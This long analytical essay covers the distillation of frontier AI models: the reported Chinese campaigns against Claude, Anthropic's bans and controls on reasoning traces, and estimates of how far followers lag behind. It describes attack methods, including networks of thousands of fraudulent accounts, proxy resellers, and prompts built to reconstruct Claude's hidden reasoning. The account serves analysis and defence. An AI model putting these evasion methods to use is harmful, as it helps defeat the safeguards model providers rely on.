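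Just Security replies that the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, that authors can sue American labs in American courts, and that the government has its own interest in keeping advanced AI from the Chinese military. These are reasons to treat organised fraud by a foreign company differently from web scraping, but they don't justify stopping an American start-up that pays for Claude under its own name from training a model on its outputs.

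### American companies that lost access

Anthropic's best-known refusals to American companies in 2025 had little to do with distillation. In early June it cut off most of the direct access to Claude 3 models that it sold to Windsurf, the maker of an AI programming tool. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that the company had less than five days' notice and had wanted to pay for the full capacity. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told a TechCrunch conference that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said that Anthropic was short of compute and preferred to keep it for lasting customers. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July. Another start-up, Cognition, bought Windsurf and announced that Windsurf's users had full access to Claude again.

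At the end of July, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. According to Wired, which reported the decision on 1 August, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing it with its own models on programming, writing and safety. Anthropic said that OpenAI's engineers had violated its terms by using its programming tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard in the industry, and called the decision disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests.

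The two accounts differ mainly over where testing a rival ends and building a competing product begins. Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude to build competing products, but a developer that measures its unfinished model against Claude and then fixes the weaknesses is doing both. Google had tested GPT-4 through OpenAI's API in the same way while preparing its first Gemini report. Losing access to Claude cannot have delayed GPT-5 much, since OpenAI released it in the first week of August. The Windsurf case did more to warn companies that build their products on a lab's model. They can lose access within days if one of the lab's competitors tries to buy them.

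### ByteDance, the follower that reportedly complied

ByteDance may show what happens to a follower that gives up distillation. Stan, citing The Information, reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade its researchers to distil rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result. The ban came years before the US government threatened sanctions. As of August 2026, ByteDance was the only major Chinese lab that Anthropic had not accused of distillation.

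In December 2023 The Verge reported, citing internal documents, that ByteDance had relied on OpenAI's API while developing its own language model. ByteDance said it had used GPT-generated data early in the project but removed it from the training data around mid-2023. OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account while it investigated, though it described the company's use of the API as minimal. ByteDance's explanation is consistent with a ban that began in 2023, but its researchers had already learned something from OpenAI's models by then.

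ByteDance appeared to be keeping pace with DeepSeek in 2025. In April it reported that its Seed1.5-Thinking reasoning model scored 86.7% on AIME 2024 and 77.3% on GPQA, about seven and six points more than DeepSeek's R1 had scored three months earlier. The AIME lead amounts to about one question. ByteDance's system for IMO problems also came out four months before DeepSeekMath-V2. By August 2026, according to Stan, several smaller Chinese companies that Anthropic had accused were ahead of ByteDance, but the article doesn't include the tests or the margins.

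If ByteDance fell behind in 2026, the ban is one possible reason. Another is that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba publish many of their weights and can learn from what outside developers do with them, while ByteDance has kept its main models private. ByteDance's competitors may also have had better ideas. The story of a founder who chose honesty over speed suits a company that wants to avoid American sanctions, and outsiders cannot check how strictly its researchers obeyed him.

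ByteDance's money makes it even harder to draw a general conclusion. A company with TikTok's revenue can pay people to write training examples and afford many failed RL runs, so it can replace much of what others might take from Claude. Its strong results in 2025 therefore don't show that a start-up such as Moonshot AI could have done as well without distillation. ByteDance could learn more about the effect of its own ban by training two copies of the same base model, one with rivals' outputs and one without, and recording how much extra compute the second needed to catch up.

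## Rate limits, identity checks and account bans at Anthropic

ByteDance's founder reportedly kept his researchers from distilling rivals' models by forbidding it. A company with no such rule will keep collecting a model's outputs until the model's developer stops it. Per-account rate limits, the most obvious tool, do little against a company with thousands of accounts.

Suppose a developer wants 20 billion tokens of a model's answers, which is 20 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the lab lets each account generate 1 million tokens a day. The limit is invented, since real ones depend on the model and on how much the customer spends. With $n$ accounts, each allowed $L$ tokens a day, collecting $D$ tokens takes $t$ days:

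$$t = \frac{D}{nL}$$

| Accounts | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55 years |
| 100 | 200 days |
| 3,500 | 6 days |
| 24,000 | 20 hours |

The numbers of accounts in the last two rows are ones Anthropic has reported. If the lab cut the limit to 100,000 tokens a day, 3,500 accounts would still finish in 57 days, and many honest developers would run out of tokens partway through the day. If the lab could tell that one customer controlled all 3,500 accounts, it could apply a single limit to the group, and the job would again take 55 years. Fast bans also help, because an account that works at a steady pace and is banned after two hours yields about 83,000 tokens. The rival developer would then need 240,000 accounts.

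### What Anthropic reported in February 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's share was only about 1%, but it was 15 times the 10,000 transcripts that Anthropic uses as a rough threshold for successful distillation. Unusually, some of DeepSeek's prompts had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that DeepSeek could use the grades as rewards in RL. This method works even when software can't check the answers. Other prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it, which gave DeepSeek a substitute for the hidden reasoning trace.

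Moonshot targeted Claude's capabilities in programming, tool use, computer vision and agents that operate a computer, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. It used hundreds of accounts of various types, and this variety made it harder for Anthropic to see that the accounts were connected. If there were fewer than 1,000 accounts, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each, about five times the average for all three companies.

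Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A rival that can do this starts collecting data almost as soon as a model is released, so any delay has to come from limits on how much it can collect or from the time it takes to train on the data.

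Anthropic identified the three companies from internet addresses, payment methods and other data attached to the requests. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot verify who was behind the accounts.

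Anthropic also claimed that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and used this to argue for keeping export controls on chips. The exchange counts can't support that claim. Interconnects calls the number of exchanges a crude measure of impact. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher model's outputs make a student model worse, so a lab has to work out how to use them. Volume was not the obstacle, since MiniMax collected 16 times as many exchanges as there were examples in DeepSeek's final fine-tuning set for R1, which had about 800,000.

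### Larger campaigns by September

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of distilling Claude, including Alibaba, Z.ai, Xiaomi and the three it had accused in February, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba, over nine times the total it had reported in February for three companies. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). That averages roughly one exchange per account every 100 seconds.

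Anthropic had already accused Alibaba once that year, with much lower figures. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The two periods overlap, so the totals can't be added. If the earlier count was complete, at least 122 million exchanges came in the eight weeks after 5 June, or more than 2 million a day. Either the traffic grew sharply after Anthropic's first count or Anthropic missed much of it the first time.

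The labs had also changed how they collected data. In February Anthropic described the signs of distillation as huge volume, repetitive prompts and a narrow focus on skills that are valuable in training. By September, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot were sending Claude their users' conversations with their own models and training on its replies. In other cases, labs passed users' requests to Claude without telling the users. Real people's questions are varied and cover ordinary subjects, so it is much harder to tell from their content that they are being used for distillation.

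Some labs also bought transcripts from proxy services, which resell access to American models and save their customers' conversations without permission. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this route much harder to stop than direct collection. The prompts may have come from a programmer who just wanted help with a bug. Anthropic can close the reseller's accounts, but by then the reseller has the transcripts and can sell them to several labs. The practice also exposes users, because some of the conversations that labs fed to Claude contained sensitive information from individuals, multinational companies and people connected to governments.

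### Identity checks at Anthropic and OpenAI

Identity checks make each extra account harder to open and give the lab information it can use to link accounts. In February Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters used most. Labs usually want to attract these same groups with easy or cheap access.

OpenAI had introduced a broader check in April 2025 for developers who wanted its most advanced models through the API. Someone at the organisation had to show a government ID from a country OpenAI serves, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Under such a rule, a rival would need 3,500 different IDs to open 3,500 verified accounts within 90 days. An honest company gives up a few minutes and some privacy, but it cannot be verified if nobody on its staff holds an ID that OpenAI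 accepts.

An ID check applies only when someone opens an account. The Hacker News reports that proxy services also use API keys stolen from legitimate customers, who would already have passed any check. Labs also sell their models through cloud companies and other intermediaries, which have their own procedures for admitting customers. In one case, a proxy network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. A lab facing such a network has to judge accounts by their activity as well as by who opened them.

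### The controls of October 2026

On 12 October Anthropic announced that new methods had cut the data that distillers harvest from Claude by around 90 to 99%. The methods mostly protect Claude's reasoning, because in Anthropic's tests a student model learned more from full reasoning traces than from summaries. 许 describes three layers.

Anthropic first limited what customers can do with reasoning they cannot read. An API generally has no memory between requests, so the customer's software resends the conversation each time, including the model's earlier reasoning in protected form. Someone who can edit this history can keep trying variations until the model reveals some of the reasoning. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the history when they use Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5. Older Claude models cannot read the reasoning of newer ones, so a customer cannot use a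 weaker model to reveal a stronger model's reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can reuse the reasoning, so accounts in a network cannot share it.

Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier to detect and block attempts to extract reasoning. Systems of this kind usually run a check that uses little compute on every request, then a more careful one on the requests it flags. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests. The company considers the system nearly as strong as the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons.

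The third layer makes repeated attempts expensive. Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying, and since 24 September it has charged for requests that a safeguard blocks, provided that the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. Before that, a distiller could test thousands of wordings and pay only for the ones that worked. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a distiller needs $1/p$ attempts on average for one success. At the rates OpenAI reported from its own test, that is about two attempts for GPT-6 Astra and 500 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and paying for all 500 makes a trace very expensive. However, the formula assumes that attempts are independent, and a distiller who finds a wording that works can reuse it until the lab notices.

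Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after they began an attack.

### What the 90 to 99% figure measures

Anthropic has described the improvement in several ways. The summary attached to its announcement refers to the "rate of distillation", and the opening paragraph refers to the amount of data harvested. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the most precise version, quoting the company as saying that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" was 10 to 100 times lower than before. The figure therefore concerns hidden reasoning, and distillers could still train on the answers and summaries that any customer receives.

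The range is also wide, from 1% to 10% of the data kept, and for a large campaign even 1% may be enough for the distiller. The table applies both reductions to the volumes Anthropic reported earlier. It gives a rough idea of the scale, because it assumes that every exchange yielded the same amount of reasoning, which is surely wrong.

| Campaign | Exchanges reported | Left after a 90% fall | Left after a 99% fall |
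|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (February) | 150,000 | 15,000 | 1,500 |
| Moonshot AI (February) | 3.4 million | 340,000 | 34,000 |
| MiniMax (February) | 13 million | 1.3 million | 130,000 |
| Alibaba (September) | 151 million | 15.1 million | 1.5 million |

A 99% cut would bring only DeepSeek's campaign below Anthropic's threshold of 10,000 transcripts, and a 90% cut would bring none below it. The s1 project needed just 1,000 traces, but followers now want skills that take more examples to teach, so a 99% cut would affect them. A 90% cut might make little difference to a company that had been collecting far more than it needed.

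Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so a fall in its count may overstate the real fall. Suppose distillers used to extract 100 million reasoning tokens a day, of which Anthropic detected 80 million, and it now detects 4 million, a fall of 95%. If the remaining distillers hide better and Anthropic detects only a fifth of what they take, the real total is 20 million, a fall of 80%. The two counts of Alibaba's traffic show that Anthropic's count for a campaign can change a lot within months. Anthropic also cannot see transcripts that resellers collected earlier and sell later.

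Anthropic described the evidence as early. It could get a better estimate by hiring outsiders to run distillation campaigns against Claude without telling the team that bans accounts, then comparing what the outsiders extracted with what the team detected.

### Who pays for the controls

Distillers are paying customers. According to 许, Anthropic gave up "meaningful" revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of their traffic, and complained that the industry's incentives make it easier to do nothing. The amount is hard to judge without prices, but at a hypothetical average of $5 per million tokens, each trillion tokens would bring in $5 million.

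Honest developers face other burdens too. Some had to update their software because of the new rules on reasoning. Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% can disrupt an agent, which may send the model hundreds of requests to finish one job. If each request had an independent 0.1% chance of being blocked, an agent that made 1,000 requests would be blocked at least once 63% of the time. In practice errors probably cluster, so most developers would never see one while a few, perhaps those who often ask Claude to explain how it reached an answer, would see many.

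Anthropic also charges the few legitimate customers whose requests it blocks by mistake. Their share of blocked requests depends on how common real attacks are. If 1,000 of every million requests are attempts to extract reasoning, a classifier that catches 950 of them and has a false-positive rate of 0.1% also blocks 999 legitimate requests, which is more than half of all the requests it blocks. If attacks are ten times as common, the legitimate share falls to about a tenth. Anthropic can reduce the harm by tightening limits only after repeated attempts, since legitimate customers are less likely than distillers to trigger the classifier repeatedly.

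### The government's advice

The White House addressed distillation in an April 2026 memorandum, NSTM-4. On 8 September, two days before Anthropic's threat report, the NSA, CISA and FBI published their joint advisory, which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies believe the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They make three recommendations to American AI companies.

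To detect unusual accounts and behaviour, the agencies suggest that companies look for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, subscriptions with far more usage than expected for their price, and accounts that process as much text as a large business. A start-up launching a popular product may show the same signs, so they are a better reason to ask questions than to ban an account.

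They also advise companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. This is a targeted version of the altered traces that researchers have tested. Altering only suspects' responses spares most customers the loss of accuracy, but it is worse than a block for wrongly suspected customers. A developer may put a subtly worse answer into a product, whereas they could complain about a failed request or rephrase it. The advisory also reports that Chinese companies check the quality of the data they collect to detect such countermeasures, so the intended targets are the most likely to notice the changes.

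The third recommendation is to share information among model developers, cloud companies and the services that combine many models behind one API. If a network spreads 3,500 accounts evenly over four providers, each provider sees fewer than 900. If the providers compare payment details and timing, they can find the whole network. Anthropic had been sharing technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and authorities since at least February.

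The advisory claims more about the threat than its evidence supports. It calls distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development. Besides the dates that do not fit R1, its list for Moonshot has some odd entries, such as gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI gave away that model's weights, so Moonshot could run it on its own computers without an account. The advisory also alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June, and government testers published results for K3 on 23 July. Moonshot therefore had about six weeks at most to collect the data and train on it, which is enough time for late fine-tuning but not for building the model.

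China responded to the American accusations by warning of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale.

### From Claude to Astra to Gemini

When Anthropic announced its controls, it warned that distillers would move to less protected models unless other companies also defended theirs. Distillers seem to have moved within weeks. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs*, their favourite target by late October was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in early September. DeepSeek and Moonshot were among the labs that used it. OpenAI had been checking some customers' IDs for a year and a half by then, but whatever checks it applied to Astra did not keep these labs out.

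After OpenAI made its models' reasoning harder to extract, the labs distilling them switched targets again. On 26 November Reuters reported that Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). A week later The Information reported that many Chinese developers were turning to Google's latest models (*Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*). *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4* (Faisal, 2026) identifies these models as Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon. Google DeepMind had noticed a sharp rise in unusual demand, with request patterns that resembled distillation.

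AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026) cites two people familiar with Google's internal discussions, who say the company is banning suspicious accounts and preparing further measures. Google has not commented publicly. It had replaced Gemini's traces with summaries in 2025, which gave it some protection, but its reported response is closer to Anthropic's measures in February than to the controls of October.

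These moves are better evidence than Anthropic's own percentages that its controls had some effect, because they do not depend on what Anthropic can detect. A lab that could still get everything it wanted from Claude would have less reason to rebuild its data collection around another model. But distillers also switch to newly released models, as MiniMax did within a day, and Gemini 4 was new. A person familiar with Moonshot gave Reuters both explanations, saying that safeguards had slowed the company's work and that the latest models from Google and Meta were good enough to be attractive substitutes.

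If distillers can switch teachers, Anthropic's controls set a follower back only by the difference between Claude and the best model it can still distil, plus the time it takes to switch. The setback could be large if Claude is well ahead at some skill, such as programming, and close to nothing if Gemini 4 is as good. When one company tightens its controls, the next company's controls become more valuable, because fewer good teachers remain. Followers can always distil open-weight models, which no account ban can protect, but those are months behind the best closed ones.

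The only specific delay reported is that of Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which was planned for November but missed that date. One of Reuters' sources partly blamed tougher safeguards against distillation. But the model has about 3 trillion parameters, more than nine times as many as GLM-5.3, and ordinary engineering problems could easily delay a jump that large. New American rules on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November and may push the release into 2027, though they came too late to explain much of the original delay. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4 as a stopgap.

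Reuters' sources did not estimate how many weeks the safeguards had delayed either company. But they said that if Moonshot lost all access to the chips it rents abroad to train its models, the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more.

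## How far behind followers are, and how much of the gap secrecy explains

In the first half of 2026, measurements put the best Chinese and open-weight models between four and eight months behind the best American ones, depending on the method. Such measurements are too coarse to show how much a few months of tighter safeguards slowed Moonshot or Z.ai.

### Measured lags

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-5 scores 150. It measures China's lag on a given day as the time since an American model first outscored that day's best Chinese model by more than one point. Across all days from 2023 to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The lag later shrank, but by the end of 2025 it was back above eight months because no Chinese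 model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did so in January 2026.

For open-weight models, Epoch AI uses a more lenient test. It recalculates the index many times on resampled benchmark results, and counts an open model as level with an earlier closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these runs. By this test, open models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. If the open model must have the higher score, the 2026 figure rises to six months.

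The same study puts the gap at 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. The best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress. Estimates of four, six and seven months are therefore all defensible from the same data.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, runs its own benchmarks and analyses them with a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability $\theta_i$ for each model and a difficulty $b_j$ for each task. The probability that model $i$ solves task $j$ is

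$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

so a model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI then looks for the date when American models had the same ability. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April, performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from June, was level with GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

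| Source | Follower | Period | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese model | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model | January to May 2026 | 4 on average, 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6 |

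Most of these rows are not comparable. Epoch AI's averages of three and seven months cover almost the same years, but the three-month average comes from the lenient test and includes American open models such as Meta's Llama 3.1. Epoch AI does compare its two open-weight figures, which suggest that the lag grew slightly in 2026.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, looked closer to the leaders. Taboga (2026) notes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that it ranked third on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, about level with Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 less than three months earlier. Kimi K3 also beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But UK AISI and CAISI found that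 it never achieved the most serious kind of software exploit in 41 attempts, while the best closed models did so in 20 of 41 on average. They tested only hacking, so they did not estimate an overall lag.

Some reports express the gap as a percentage, which can make it seem trivial. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a 2.7% gap from Stanford's AI Index. Epoch AI's gap of 8 points is only 5% of the top score in its May data, but it represents about seven months of progress.

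### Benchmarks that flatter followers

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI estimated a gap of eight months, partly because it included tests that developers could not train on. One was PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting a program in another programming language. Another was ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen.

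| Test | Availability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |

V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by five points on the public software test and by 16 on the private one. Similarly, Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

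Followers may do better on public tests because they train with those tests in mind. Epoch AI considers this plausible for open models in general. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, says Chinese labs approach benchmarks differently because they need good scores to build momentum and brand recognition. But some of the difference would appear even without such training. When several models score above 90% on a mathematics test, their scores can't differ much, and PortBench is harder.

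A developer can also choose which results to publish. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3. The model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. CAISI committed to its tests for V4 Pro before seeing the results, which rules out this kind of selection, although outsiders can't check the private tests.

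Public indices can also understate the gap because leading labs keep some of their best models off the market. If the gap is larger than it looks, some of the catching up that officials attribute to distillation may not have happened.

### A simple model of the gap

The numbers in this model are invented, but it shows how secrecy could affect the gap over time. Suppose the leader gains $r$ units of capability a month and the follower gains $s$ units through its own work. Each month, a fraction $d$ of the gap $G$ also leaks to the follower, whether through papers, departing staff, model outputs or anything else. The gap then changes at the rate

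$$\frac{dG}{dt} = r - s - dG$$

and settles at $(r-s)/d$, where the leak exactly offsets the leader's faster progress. With $r = 1$, $s = 0.6$ and $d = 0.1$, it settles at 4. The leader gains one unit a month, so this follower is four months behind. It makes 0.6 units of progress a month on its own and gets the other 0.4 from the leak.

Suppose new secrecy measures halve the leak, so that $d$ falls to 0.05. The gap eventually doubles to 8, but after $t$ months it is only

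$$G(t) = 8 - 4e^{-0.05t}$$

which gives 5.0 after six months, 5.8 after a year and 6.8 after two years. A rise of one month in half a year is smaller than the differences between Epoch AI's and CAISI's measurements. If the lag has not visibly grown a few months after a lab tightens its controls, that is therefore weak evidence that the controls failed.

The size of the gap alone doesn't show how much secrecy contributes. A follower with $s = 0.6$ and $d = 0.05$ ends up eight months behind because little leaks to it. Another follower, with $s = 0.2$ and $d = 0.1$, ends up equally far behind because its own progress is slow.

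The trend is more informative, because the leading labs have been disclosing less for over three years. If they had halved the leak when OpenAI released GPT-4 and nothing else had changed, the example's gap would have grown from 4 months to 7.4 months by May 2026. Epoch AI's measurements show no comparable growth. Either the leak fell by much less than half, or followers' own progress sped up enough to offset the effect. The second explanation is plausible because followers had much more money by 2026.

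Training time sets a rough upper limit on how much of a follower's lag can come from what the leader withholds at release. A follower that knew the whole method would still need Epoch AI's three months for a training run. If the lag is six months, secrecy after release can explain at most three of them, and a shortage of chips or a late start may explain part of those three. The limit is one month for a four-month lag and five months for an eight-month lag. These limits leave out what the leader gains by keeping ideas secret before release. A follower that works on the same idea in parallel could also finish sooner.

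### How much Gan's model attributes to leaks

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a more detailed version of this model to study how long a country could pause AI development before a rival overtook it. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calls the leak diffusion. In the simplest form of his model, the follower catches a leader that stops completely after

$$T = \frac{1}{d}\ln\left(1+\frac{dG_0}{s}\right)$$

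months, where $G_0$ is the gap when the leader stops. The follower slows down as it approaches, because less of the gap remains to leak.

Gan took two figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: the follower is six months behind the leader, and it would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. From these he calculated that 10.6% of the gap leaks each month and that the leak initially provides 81% of the follower's progress, about twice the 40% share in the invented example.

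The difference comes mainly from the assumed catch-up time. In the invented example, the follower would catch up in about five months if the leader stopped, not much longer than its four-month lag. Gan's follower would take 12 months, twice its lag, so it must be slow on its own and depend heavily on the leak. In a simplified calculation that keeps the catch-up time at 12 months, Gan gets a share of 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag. He says the 81% comes from the model and hasn't been measured directly, so it can't establish how much Chinese labs depend on American ones.

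His model does help to compare policies. Halving the leak lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, a stand-in for chip restrictions, lengthens it to 13.5. The labs' measures would probably cut the leak by less than half, because they can protect reasoning traces and delay papers, but much of what leaks is beyond their control, including the knowledge that a result is possible.

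### The dispute over distillation

American officials attribute much of the followers' progress to leakage through distillation. A US official says in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story from November, that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The NSA, CISA and FBI had already called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report which found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models".

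Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, telling Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both accounts could be partly right, since one factor among several can still be the largest. Neither side in the Reuters story estimated how many months distillation had saved.

Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, which show that distillation is now routine in Chinese industry. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages for training an Alibaba model. In another, from February 2026, researchers at the same university and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o, by then almost two years old, write plans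 for teams of programming agents, then used the plans to train a smaller model. Projects like these can make useful products cheaper, but they don't explain how a lab gets close to the newest American models.

Anthropic accused Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting data through more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in the largest known campaigns of this kind. Soon afterwards, Lambert estimated in Interconnects that these exchanges produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, most of them MiniMax's, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. By comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert worked on, had 20 billion tokens. He thought the data from Claude could meaningfully improve the two companies' models.

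Even so, Lambert doubted that distillation was "a crucial factor" in what these labs achieve after pretraining, or that anyone could easily measure its effect in months. One reason was that RL depends on a model's own attempts, and he judged from the Chinese labs' published research that they run it very well despite having fewer chips. He also expected Claude to become less valuable as a teacher within months, once other models had learned to work as agents. But he accepted that distillation can help a great deal when a lab has no training process of its own for a skill.

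Lambert wrote in February 2026, before Anthropic reported far larger campaigns. At his rate of tokens per exchange, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic later attributed to operators linked to Alibaba would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, roughly a tenth to a quarter of the text on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B. The exchanges may have been shorter than he assumed, but with that much material a lab could do more than fine-tune a few skills. His argument about RL applies regardless of the amount.

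The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's uneven results may also be a sign of distillation. Since safeguards make examples of hacking hard to collect from American models, a model trained heavily on their outputs might do well at ordinary programming but badly at exploits. But RL mostly on ordinary programming would produce the same result.

### Evidence from a public leaderboard

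If followers benefit from what leaders achieve, a follower's next model should improve more when its rivals are stronger. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, looked for this pattern in data from LM Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the site's top model and its tenth shrank by 53%, and the gap between the top model and the fiftieth shrank by 66%.

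The researchers examined 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers replaced its best model, using separate ratings for eight categories such as coding and creative writing. Developers improved most where they had been furthest behind. For every extra 10 points a developer trailed in a category, its next model tended to improve by an extra 4.8 points. Random error in the ratings would produce some of this pattern, because a model rated too low by chance tends to have a better-rated successor, but the researchers estimated that this explains less than a third of the effect.

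A gap can be large because the developer is weak in a category or because a rival is strong. To separate the two, Raman and colleagues estimated

$$\text{new rating} = \rho \times \text{old rating} + c \times \text{best rival's rating} + \text{adjustments}$$

where the adjustments allow for each developer's usual strength in a category and for the quarter of the year. They found that $c$ was −0.078, with a standard error of 0.116, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.31 to 0.15. They therefore found no evidence that a stronger rival leads to a stronger next model. Developers seem to have caught up mainly by fixing their own weaknesses.

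In 2025 and 2026, these developers replaced their best models about every two and a half months on average. Under the simple model of the gap, if a tenth of the gap leaked each month, $c$ would be about 0.22 over two and a half months, which is outside the interval. Taken at face value, this suggests a smaller leak than in the invented example or in Gan's calibration.

However, the test would miss some important kinds of leak. The adjustment for each quarter removes anything that raised all the developers' ratings at once, so a discovery that spread quickly to everyone would not show up in $c$. The 12 developers also seem to include leaders, which have less to learn from rivals. Arena voters may care about style as much as ability. The simple model also fits the data poorly, since it predicts a $\rho$ of about 0.8 and the estimate was 0.36. The researchers warn that observational data can't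 show what caused the convergence.

### Chip limits and access limits at the same time

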